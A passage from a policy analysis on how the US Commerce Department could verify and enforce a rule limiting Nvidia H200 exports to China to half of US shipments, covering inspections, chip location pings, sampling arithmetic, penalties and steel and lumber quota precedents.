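A subpoena can only produce records that exist, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, so an American data centre may have no legal duty to keep a list of its chips for BIS. Foreign data centres in BIS's Validated End User programme, which lets pre-approved sites import chips without a separate licence each time, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. From 2029, companies might also discard records of the first H200 sales, because BIS's retention period is five years, although those chips still count towards the cumulative US base.

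BIS can also survey a whole industry and require answers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness. It did so in 2024 to study American companies' reliance on older types of chips. Congress has to renew this authority periodically, so the official should check that it is in force.

In a useful survey, every company that runs more than, say, 1,000 H200s would report how many it had received at each US site by a fixed date. Each should count only the chips it operates, to avoid double counting. The answers would come from a few dozen companies and cover nearly all of the base.

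Staff time is likely to be the main constraint. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, who could do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

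### Inspecting data centres

A physical inspection can establish that a chip exists, works and is in the United States. Inspectors get a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks beforehand, then check a random sample. The January rule does not require American buyers to admit inspectors, who would therefore need the owner's consent or separate legal authority.

Labels alone are weak evidence. In a 2026 case, prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines already sent to China. An inspector should therefore switch the machine on and verify the chip's identity through attestation, which uses a secret cryptographic key inside the chip.

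Inspecting by live video is cheaper than visiting the site. The auditor directs an employee with a camera around the building and gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code, so that a prerecorded video would not work. However, convincing live fakes are becoming easier to produce, and dummy servers remain a problem.

Another proposal would require owners to mail randomly chosen chips to a government office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective. Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree in *Tracking AI Chips* and prefer physical inspections and location pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that video, inventory software and mailed chips were not secure enough.

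CSET's caution seems right for the US base. Someone could fly a chip from Shanghai to California well within 48 hours, so meeting the deadline proves little without a carrier's record of where it collected the parcel. Removing the chips would be a minor burden, though. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year, so operators already have procedures for swapping them.

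Electricity use provides a rough check on the number of chips at a whole site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing a data centre's actual power use with the amount its declared chips should need. Ten thousand H200 modules at 700 watts each would draw 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A site that never exceeds 4 megawatts either has fewer chips or never runs them all near full load at once. The H100 module has the same 700-watt limit, so an electricity meter cannot detect H100s that the exporter has counted as H200s.

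### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and intended location, which owners update when they sell or move the chip. With a complete registry, an official could calculate the US base by counting rows, but BIS has no such registry. Building one would be laborious because somebody would have to keep track of millions of separate chips from the factory to the final buyer, a difficulty that Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes.

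CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. The chip designer would be a poor choice for the ratio limit, because a higher US count would raise its own export ceiling.

A registry records where chips should be. Location verification tests whether they are there. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or ping, from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time puts an upper bound on the distance:

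maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Virginia within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A reply from China, about 11,000 kilometres away, would take at least 73 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but even a faster cable cannot bring the reply time below this minimum. To fake a US location, they would need to copy the chip's secret key or take control of the server that does the timing.

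Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart but precise enough to tell Virginia from China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a location means little without knowing who uses the chip, since a server in Singapore might serve an American company or a Chinese one. The objection is weaker here, because the US base depends mainly on the country where the chip is in use. However, an H200 that is in California only for testing before export would also look like an American chip from its pings.

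Location checks can do little to verify H200s in 2026. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which would be less than 9 percent of the break-even base even if all of them were H200s at American sites. Probably none of them are H200s, because Voltgrid News reports that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

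That restriction may come from software. Researchers have built rudimentary ping-based location tracking on the H100, which has the same processor as the H200. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could implement location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

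The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips that leave the country. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and in November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Even if it passed, it would do little to verify the US base, because it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. BIS's earlier location-verification requirement also concerned chips abroad. As IFP noted, it was a condition of the National Validated End User authorisation in the AI Diffusion Rule, which has been rescinded.

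Most of the recent research on checking chip inventories consists of proposals and models:

| Method | What people have tested or used | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location pings | A rudimentary H100 prototype; Nvidia's tool on newer chips | A network of timing servers run by an independent body; any use on the H200 |
| Physical inspection | BIS checks on exported goods abroad | Random samples of chips in American data centres |
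| Posted chips | A study of how often chips need replacing | The return requests themselves |
| Power comparison | None for AI chip counts | Estimating the number of chips at a site |
| Registry | Inventory logs at pre-approved data centres abroad | One record of every chip and owner |

Law enforcement can follow new shipments more directly with hidden trackers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have placed them in selected shipments of AI chips that they considered likely to end up in China. BIS could do the same with a domestic order from a buyer it suspects, but trackers cannot show where chips that Nvidia sold two years ago have gone.

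CSET also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But CSET modelled a search for smuggled chips among large numbers of exports, whereas an audit of the US base may need only a few checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million to develop the software. If each inspection cost $50,000, inspections would be cheaper than the network until an audit needed between 50 and 270 of them.

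### How many chips to check

The number of checks depends on how much of the ledger would have to be false for the exports to break the limit. If a share *p* of the entries is false, the chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, the official needs:

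*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

This takes 29 checks if 10 percent of entries are false, and 299 if 1 percent are. The size of the ledger hardly matters, so 29 checks work about as well on 100,000 entries as on 1,700,000.

In the Nvidia example, the approved exports would exceed the limit only if at least 540,264 of the 1,700,000 entries, or about 32 percent, were false. If that many were false, eight random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If all eight chips are genuine, the official has good reason to believe that the base is large enough to keep the approved exports within the limit, but not that the figure of 1,700,000 is accurate.

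With a smaller certified base, the same exports leave less headroom and require far more checks:

| Certified US base | False share needed for a breach | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250,000 | 48.5% | 5 |
| 1,700,000 | 31.8% | 8 |
| 1,300,000 | 10.8% | 27 |
| 1,200,000 | 3.4% | 88 |
| 1,170,000 | 0.9% | 340 |
| 1,160,000 | 0.02% | About 13,200 |

An official who cannot carry out 340 checks can reduce the number needed by approving fewer chips. If the exporter certifies 1,170,000 and BIS licenses 500,000 chips instead of 579,868, a cut of 14 percent, the break-even base falls to 1,000,000. About 15 percent of the ledger would then have to be false for exports to exceed the limit, so 20 checks would be enough.

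The headroom is also large enough to absorb substantial smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Many of those were other models or came through Southeast Asia. But even if 450,000 had been H200s that front companies bought in the United States, removing them would leave a base of 1,250,000, which is still above the break-even base.

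One false entry does not prove a breach. Large ledgers contain honest mistakes, and if 2 percent of the entries are wrong, eight checks have a 15 percent chance of finding at least one wrong entry. An official who finds one should therefore enlarge the sample. If 100 checks turn up five false entries, the official can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 10 percent of the ledger is false. That leaves at least 1.5 million genuine chips, which is more than enough.

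### Why real samples are harder

This arithmetic assumes that each check is an independent random draw from the ledger, but chips are grouped in servers of eight and data centres of thousands. If one chip at a site is missing, its neighbours probably are too.

Suppose inspectors check 100 chips at each of three sites. Statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of chips checked per site and *r* measures how alike the chips at a site are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.9, the 300 checks are equivalent to 300 ÷ 90.1, or about three, independent checks. If 32 percent of the ledger's entries were false, three independent checks would find a false entry only about two-thirds of the time.

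Choosing sites at random causes another error, because sites differ in size. If ten large data centres hold 1,000,000 chips between them and 700 small ones hold 1,000 each, a randomly chosen site has a 1.4 percent chance of being one of the large ones, even though they hold 59 percent of the chips. The official should instead draw serial numbers at random from the ledger and visit the sites where those chips are listed. A sample of eight chips may require visits to eight cities, so the cost of an inspection matters even when the sample is tiny. If an owner refuses access, the official should count that chip as false, since otherwise an exporter's worst entries would be the easiest to hide.

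A missing chip may have failed or gone to another owner after its sale, and in either case it still counts in the US base. At the replacement rate that engineers measured on A100s and H100s, failures alone would take about 7,650 of 1,700,000 chips out of service each year. An inspector who finds an empty slot should therefore check the delivery and disposal records before marking the entry as false.

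Double counting is the hardest error to find by sampling. Suppose an exporter has 850,000 real chips and lists each one twice, under two different serial numbers. Half the ledger is false, but the exporter can produce every chip an inspector asks for, so eight visits will almost certainly find nothing wrong. The inspector has to see the same chip twice to discover the duplication, and would need about 3,200 random checks for a 95 percent chance of that.

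Inspectors can detect a chip that is presented twice under different serial number labels by recording the key inside every chip they examine. Inspecting several sites at the same time also stops an owner from moving the same servers between buildings to have them counted again. Neither precaution is needed for chips that the buyers have confirmed from their own purchase records, because a company that paid for 50,000 chips has no reason to report 100,000.

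## Enforcing the limit when the figures are confidential

The January rule mentions the ratio limit only among the things an applicant must show to get case-by-case review. It does not forbid exporting more than 50 percent of the US base. A company that does so breaks the law only if it also does something else, such as filing a false certification, ignoring a condition of its licence or exporting before it has filed the certification.

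BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is stricter. Exporters violate it if they ship chips without a licence to a data centre they know is above the rule's threshold for Chinese customers, whatever they have certified. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The January rule has no automatic sanction for an exporter that exceeds the 50 percent limit. Its one automatic sanction concerns testing laboratories. BIS may disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and every exporter that uses that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

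### How the limit can become binding

BIS can make the limit binding by writing it into a licence as a condition. It would then only have to show that exports had passed half of the US base, because breaking a licence condition is itself a violation. Licences are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether BIS has done this. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia said that its approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". "Limited volumes" probably means the number of chips on each licence. An exporter that ships 80,000 chips on a licence for 75,000 has broken the licence, however large its US base is.

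The certification also creates a continuing duty, because under the Export Control Reform Act a statement to the Commerce Department stays in effect and whoever made it must report in writing any material change. According to the test reproduced in the legal database Casemine, the duty begins when the exporter has information that would indicate to a "reasonably prudent person" that a material fact has changed.

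Suppose an exporter certifies a US base of 1,500,000 chips in March, and in June a server maker tells it that 200,000 of them went to Europe. The export ceiling falls from 750,000 to 650,000. Although the March certification was honest, the exporter breaks the law if it doesn't report the new information.

| What happens | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The application shows a ratio above 50 percent | BIS presumes denial but may approve; exports under the licence are then legal |
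| The exporter promises a certification and ships before filing it | Violation, whatever the ratio |
| The certified US base is too high, and the true ratio is above 50 percent | False certification |
| The certified US base is too high, but the true ratio is below 50 percent | Still a false certification, though BIS has less reason to pursue it |
| The figures are right, but exports under several licences together pass 50 percent | Unclear, because BIS has not said whether the limit is a running total |
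| The licence contains the limit, and exports pass it | Violation of a licence condition |

### Approvals above 50 percent

BIS may approve exports above the limit, because a presumption of denial doesn't forbid it to grant an application. CNAS therefore describes the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". If an exporter truthfully reports figures that show it would exceed the limit and BIS licenses the chips anyway, the exports are legal. BIS could also change the percentage quickly, since it does not have to invite public comment first.

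Other departments are the main check on BIS before it grants a licence. A 1995 executive order allows the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to review applications. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, who comes from Commerce, decides. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee, and the dispute can eventually reach the president. An approval over another department's objections can therefore be lawful.

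### Challenges in court

People usually use the Administrative Procedure Act to sue federal agencies over unreasonable decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from those lawsuits, in the same section that let BIS issue the January rule without public comment. A challenger can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that wanted to get off a US trade blacklist.

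An approval above 50 percent would be even harder to challenge on those grounds, because Congress never enacted the ratio and BIS would only have departed from its own policy. The challenger would also have to show that the approval had harmed the challenger itself. An American cloud company whose order arrived late might be able to show this, but a think tank probably could not, and neither would have the confidential figures.

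The 25 percent tariff gives private parties a limited way to help enforce the volume limit. Suppose an importer brings in H200s under the duty-free code for US data centres, counts them in the US base and then sends them to China. It may owe $6,250 in duty on each chip declared at $25,000. Under the False Claims Act, which covers attempts to avoid paying money owed to the government, an employee who knew about this could sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The lawsuit would also expose false entries in the US base. But the act would not cover a false ratio certification that cost the government no money.

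### Penalties and what the government must prove

The difference between the Export Control Reform Act's criminal and civil penalties matters for the dispute over enforceability. In the text on Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), the criminal provision applies to a person who "willfully" commits a violation, while the civil provision applies to "each violation" and does not mention intent.

| | Criminal case | Civil case |
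|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Federal prosecutors | BIS |
| State of mind | The person acted wilfully | The government need not prove intent |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Other penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Loss of the licence; a ban on exporting |

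The government adjusts the original $300,000 figure for inflation. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the appeals court in Washington held, under an earlier export statute, that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties without showing that the exporter knew it was breaking the law.

For a company that sells AI chips, the civil fine is far more serious than the criminal one. The $1 million criminal maximum equals the price of 40 H200s at $25,000 each, although general criminal law also allows fines of up to twice the gain from an offence. The civil maximum rises with the value of the sale. Suppose an exporter certifies a US base of 1,700,000 chips when the true figure is 1,000,000, and it exports 579,868. The true ratio is 58 percent, and 79,868 chips are over the limit. At $25,000 each, the excess chips are worth about $2 billion, so the maximum fine is about $4 billion. If BIS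 bases the violation on all 579,868 chips, because the false certification supported all of them, the maximum is about $29 billion.

BIS usually settles for much less than the maximum penalty. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, about a seventh of the maximum, for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licences. That was BIS's largest stand-alone penalty up to then.

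### Suspending and revoking licences

BIS can act against a licence much faster than it can impose a fine. Under its general regulations, it may revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice and without first proving a violation. In 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, even though it had not accused either company of misusing them. If an audit raised doubts about a certified US base, BIS could suspend the exporter's licences the same day and ask for better evidence.

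Suspension works best before the chips leave. It would have little effect on an exporter that has already stopped shipping, as Nvidia has, and it would not bring back the H200s in Hong Kong.

BIS can also punish false statements by banning a company from exporting altogether, or from receiving American goods. It banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had made false statements to it about disciplining employees. The ban stopped most of ZTE's business within weeks. BIS lifted it in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. A similar ban on Nvidia would cut off customers all over the world, and is hard to imagine over a mistaken chip count.

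### How much of the rule is unenforceable

CNAS gave two sets of reasons for calling the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". The first concerns users in China. A legitimate buyer can pass chips on to another company, front companies can hide the real customer, and military users can rent computing power over the internet. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen their customers, but Chinese law requires those companies to assist the military and security services.

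CNAS doubted that anyone could credibly make the certifications on American orders and factory capacity in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold out for the year.

McGuire agreed that the supply certification was hard to make credibly, and added that Commerce would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to prove any certification knowingly false. He thought that if BIS enforced the customer screening rule faithfully, it would probably block most or all exports, while loose enforcement would leave the original security concerns unaddressed.

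The Commerce Department told Reuters that the rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants who want case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had defended the sales in a BIS press release in January, saying they would take place "under controlled conditions". Neither these statements nor BIS's commitment to check certifications routinely explains how BIS would prove that a promise about factory capacity was false.

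The critics' case is much weaker for the ratio limit, because the government would be checking a count of past shipments:

| Condition | What the government would have to establish | Do the criticisms apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Exports within 50 percent of US shipments | How many chips went to each country | Mostly not |
| Laboratory test before export | Whether the laboratory certified the shipment | No |
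| No delay to American orders | Whether an order was late, and whether exports to China caused it | Partly; delivery dates are on record, but causes are disputable |
| No diversion of factory capacity | What the factories would otherwise have made for American users | Yes |
| No military use | What users in China do with the chips | Yes |
| Customer screening and remote access | Whether a Chinese company knows and reports its real customers | Yes |

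The diversion condition is the hardest to verify because nobody can observe what TSMC would have made if it had not made, say, 10,000 H200s for China. Domestic shipments are easier to check. If an exporter lists 10,000 H200s at a data centre in Ohio, an official can ask the data centre whether it has them.

McGuire's test of a "knowingly false" certification is also stricter than civil law requires. If the US base is 1,000,000 and the exporter certified 1,700,000, BIS can seek a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew the figure was false. Proof of knowledge matters for prison sentences and, in practice, for the size of a fine.

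The ratio limit has a different weakness because BIS left important terms undefined. On the better reading of the regulation, an exporter exceeds the limit if its exports under all its licences together are over the ceiling, even if its exports under each licence are not. Such an exporter could still argue that its certifications were true on its own reading, and courts generally do not let an agency punish someone for breaking a rule that failed to give fair notice of what it required. BIS could remove this defence for future exports by publishing a definition or writing a running total into each licence.

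CNAS's point about discretion applies fully to the ratio limit. Even with an accurate count, BIS could approve an application that it knew was over the limit.

### Why the figures are confidential

The Export Control Reform Act requires the government to withhold licence applications, licences and related information from the public, and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. BIS receives the US shipment figure as part of a licence application, so the figure gets the same protection as a customer's name or a negotiated price. The Commerce Secretary may release such information after finding that doing so is in the national interest.

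Companies have good reasons to want most of what they tell BIS kept secret. An application can reveal who is buying, how many chips they want and where they plan to put them. A rival could use this to approach the same customers, and a buyer could use it to bargain. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected competitors to read their answers.

These reasons are weaker for a national total. A US count for the H200 would help competitors estimate Nvidia's market share and average price. For example, if they knew that 1.6 million chips had brought in $40 billion, they could calculate an average price of $25,000. But the count would not identify any customer, and it would cover an ageing chip sold mostly before 2026. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already disclosed the number of Hopper chips sold outside China.

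Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a breach, but it does not prevent BIS from proving one, because BIS can use confidential figures in its own investigation and in a penalty case.

### Disclosure through Congress

The act requires BIS to provide licence information, including information withheld from the public, when the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee asks for it. The committee may publish confidential information only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The senior minority member can therefore read the US shipment figure but can't publish it without the majority's support.

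Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Nvidia and AMD licence records in November 2026. The committee said he was exercising "his authorities" and did not mention a vote.

The released papers probably do not include the US shipment figure. The committee's announcement covers the chips requested and approved, the buyers' military links and the suspected smuggling fronts. Reuters' report on the papers adds the quantities for several buyers. Neither mentions US shipments, although the committee could have used that figure to check immediately whether the approvals were within the limit. Most of the applications also predate the rule, so some may never have included that figure.

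Mast or the committee's senior Democrat could ask for the figure, because the January rule makes it part of the application. If an application's certification was still outstanding, BIS might answer that it did not yet have complete evidence on the ratio. Even that answer would show whether BIS had approved the chips before it could check the limit.

The November release also gave the public information that was six months old, because it described the licences as they stood on May 11. A committee that wants to catch a breach before the chips leave would have to ask for this information much more often.

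The president signed the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act in August 2025. It requires Commerce to report to the responsible committees each year on licence applications for certain foreign buyers, including the applicant, the item, the end user, the estimated value and the decision. Commerce must also report its checks on how those buyers use the goods. The first report was due in August 2026.

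This law does little for the ratio limit. It covers companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries that are on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List. To get case-by-case review under the January rule, an exporter must confirm that no party to the sale is on the Entity List and that the chips are not for military users. The law therefore leaves out most buyers that qualify for H200s. Tencent and Alibaba are on a separate Pentagon list, which does not trigger the reports. The reports also need not include an exporter's American sales, and they are subject to the same limits on publication as other licence information.

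### Staff and political pressure

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2024, less than half what the administration has requested for fiscal 2027. It must enforce controls on thousands of products, and smuggling takes up much of its attention. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that the government was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

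The ratio limit needs relatively little of this capacity. The released records list only 21 applications, from two chipmakers. If an official spent a full month checking the US base for each one, the work would occupy about two people for a year. Several of the checks would overlap, because applications for the same chip rely on nearly the same sales. Monitoring how Chinese companies use the chips would take far more people and might still fail.

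Whether BIS's leaders want strict checks may matter more than the number of staff. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressured staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of the three said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to a summary of the article, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

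Stanciuc's summary includes no reply from the Commerce Department. The department's statement to Reuters the same week defended the legal basis for H200 licensing but did not address the alleged pressure on staff. The allegation comes from anonymous sources, and it is not clear whether any of the objections concerned the ratio. If "recent months" means the summer and autumn of 2026, some of the approvals came after the committee's records end in May, so more than 879,868 chips were approved in total.

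Other reports describe a Commerce Department reluctant to restrict chip sales. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Trump approved action on the sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News) quotes former officials who said Lutnick's tenure was marked by "chaos" and "micromanaging", and who alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

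The announcement of the November remote-access rule fits these accounts. BIS wrote that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely attribute their own rules to others, so the wording suggests that the White House had taken some control of the matter from Commerce.

Pressure to approve licences quickly is a particular problem for the ratio limit, because officials can approve an application based on a promise and leave the count for later. If nobody checks the certification before the chips leave, BIS can no longer stop the shipment and can only seek a penalty.

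The government generally has five years to bring such a case, so a false certification from March 2026 remains punishable until March 2031. A later administration could reopen a count that current officials had ignored. But if BIS had granted a licence above the 50 percent limit on the basis of truthful figures, the later administration could not punish the exporter merely for using it.

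## Steel and lumber limits tied to US consumption

The United States got the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, to cap steel exports in 1982, and Canada to cap softwood lumber exports in 2006, each at a percentage of US consumption. Both caps depended on a US figure that changed from month to month, but that figure came from published statistics, unlike the US base for AI chips. When Canada and the United States went to arbitration over lumber in 2007, they did not dispute the facts, only the meaning of their agreement.

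### European steel, 1982 to 1985

In January 1982, seven American steelmakers complained to the Commerce Department that European governments were subsidising their mills. By August the department had found subsidies in several countries, and heavy import duties were likely to follow. Under a settlement reached on October 21, the steelmakers withdrew their complaints and the Europeans agreed to limit exports of ten products from November 1982 to the end of 1985.

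The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Certain Steel Products From Belgium, France, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1982) contains the full terms. Each product had its own limit, set as a percentage of US consumption, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision No 2872/82/ECSC* (1982) then divided these limits among the member states.

| Product | Limit as a share of US consumption | Largest national allocation |
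|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled sheet and strip | 6.81% | Germany, 33% of the limit |
| Cold-rolled sheet | 5.11% | Germany, 43% |
| Plate | 5.36% | Belgium, 47% |
| Structural shapes | 9.91% | Belgium, 25% |
| Wire rod | 4.29% | France, 48% |
| Hot-rolled bars | 2.38% | United Kingdom, 49% |
| Coated sheet | 3.27% | Germany, 57% |
| Tin plate | 2.20% | Germany, 54% |
| Rails | 8.90% | Germany, 59% |
| Sheet piling | 21.85% | Luxembourg, 31% |

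The percentages applied to apparent consumption, meaning US shipments plus imports minus exports. An appendix listed the source of each number, so anyone with the statistics could repeat the calculation. For ordinary cold-rolled sheet, for example, shipments came from category 32 in the statistics of the American Iron and Steel Institute, the industry's trade association, while exports came from one customs code and imports from two. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) also gathered steel data from public sources and reported them to a congressional subcommittee every month through 1985.

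US consumption included imports, so European steel sales slightly raised the limit on those sales. If all other suppliers provided 100,000 tons of sheet piling, the Europeans could sell about 28,000 tons under their 21.85 percent limit, because total consumption would then be about 128,000 tons. For products with limits of a few percent, the effect was tiny.

### Forecasts and corrections

The Europeans had to issue export licences before anyone knew how much steel Americans would use that year, so the limits started from a forecast. The United States chose an independent forecaster with the Europeans' agreement, so neither side could decide the consumption estimate alone. The forecaster made its first projection in October 1982 and revised it that December and in February, May, August and October 1983. The same cycle applied to 1984 and 1985.

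Each revision changed the ceilings, but it could not cancel steel that had already crossed the Atlantic. The agreement dealt with this through a correction every February, when actual consumption for the previous period replaced the forecast. Suppose the forecaster expected Americans to use 14 million tons of hot-rolled sheet and they used only 13 million:

- Ceiling on the forecast: 6.81% × 14,000,000 = 953,400 tons
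- Ceiling on the actual figure: 6.81% × 13,000,000 = 885,300 tons
- Deduction from the next year's ceiling: 68,100 tons

If consumption had exceeded the forecast, the next year's ceiling would have risen instead. The correction deducted the extra 68,100 tons later but did not treat them as a violation, since exporters had relied on the official number.

The agreement also let the Europeans move up to 5 percent of a product's limit to or from another product, as long as the total stayed the same. If American mills could not meet demand for a product, the United States could allow up to 10 percent more, or a larger amount in extraordinary circumstances.

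### Licences and certificates

Each shipment of steel needed a licence from a European government and a matching certificate, and American customs officers had to turn away steel that arrived without the certificate. An exporter evading the limit would therefore have had to get past both European and American officials. Congress had passed a law for this purpose weeks earlier, and according to the Reagan Library (1982), on the day of the agreement the president asked the Treasury to use it. Every quarter, the two sides exchanged data on the licences the Europeans had issued and the certificates the Americans had collected.

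The licensing rules also settled whether an unused approval counts against the limit, which the chip rule leaves open. Under the European Commission decision, member states counted each licence against their allocation when they issued it, rather than when the steel shipped. Exporters generally had three months to ship, and a government could reissue tonnage from licences that were returned unused. By that method, all 579,868 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for China would have counted against the ceiling from the day of approval, and AMD's 300,000 would have far exceeded it.

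A European exporting country also got tonnage back if it proved that its steel had left the United States without substantial processing. With a similar clause in the chip rule, Nvidia would know how to treat H200s that come back from Hong Kong.

### Steel outside the ten categories

Limits on ten products gave European mills a reason to sell Americans other kinds of steel. The negotiators expected this. If exports of unlisted products rose significantly, or if mills switched from carbon steel to alloy steel within a listed product, the two sides had to consult and had 60 days to stop any harmful diversion.

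Pipes and tubes caused the worst dispute. A separate exchange of letters covered them but set no binding limit, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament. It required only that the two sides consult if European exports went above 5.9 percent of US consumption, their average share in 1979 to 1981. Exports rose far above that level in 1984, and in late November the United States closed its border to European pipes and tubes for the rest of the year. A new agreement in January 1985 set a binding limit of 7.6 percent.

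In August 1985 the European Communities (1985) limited further categories of products, capping round and flat wire at 66,306 tonnes. These limits were fixed tonnages, so nobody had to forecast American consumption of wire. Each side also imposed its own measures over semi-finished steel, which other mills roll into final products. They withdrew these measures in September 1986 and brought semi-finished steel into the main agreement, as the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Arrangement in the form of an Exchange of Letters* (1986) records.

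European and American customs officers used different product codes, so the same coil of steel could fall inside a category on one side of the Atlantic and outside it on the other. Experts from both sides checked the list of products and changed some of the European codes in 1983, according to the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Exchange of Letters on the adjustment of Appendix B to the Arrangement* (1983).

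The chip rule is probably less exposed to this sort of diversion, because a new chip that needs a licence would start with a US base of zero and therefore an export ceiling of zero, whereas an unlisted steel product had no limit. That protection depends on BIS treating the new chip as a separate commodity.

### The wider steel restraints from 1984

Limits on European steel did not cover steel from Japan, South Korea or Brazil. In September 1984 President Reagan rejected the formal import quotas that the USITC had recommended. He told his trade officials to negotiate restraints with other exporting countries instead, aiming to hold imports to about 18.5 percent of the American market for finished steel. Japan accepted a limit of 5.8 percent of US consumption and South Korea 1.9 percent. The agreements ran until September 1989, and President Bush extended the programme to March 1992.

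Imports fell from about 26 percent of US steel consumption in 1984 to about 20 percent in 1988. The restraints caused only part of this decline, because the dollar also fell sharply after 1985, which made foreign steel more expensive.

### The 2006 lumber agreement

Softwood lumber is sawn from conifers, and Americans use most of it to build houses. Much of Canada's timber grows on public land, where provincial governments set the price that loggers pay. American sawmills have long argued that the price is too low and amounts to a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service's *Softwood Lumber Imports From Canada* (2016) counts four major disputes since the 1980s.

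The fourth ended with the *Softwood Lumber Agreement* (2006) between the governments of Canada and the United States. The Americans refunded about $5 billion in duties and promised not to impose new ones. In return, Canada agreed to restrain its exports whenever the US lumber price was $355 per thousand board feet or less. (A board foot is the volume of a board one foot square and one inch thick.) Each Canadian region chose between two systems:

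| US lumber price per thousand board feet | Option A: export charge | Option B: export charge | Option B: volume limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $355 | None | None | None |
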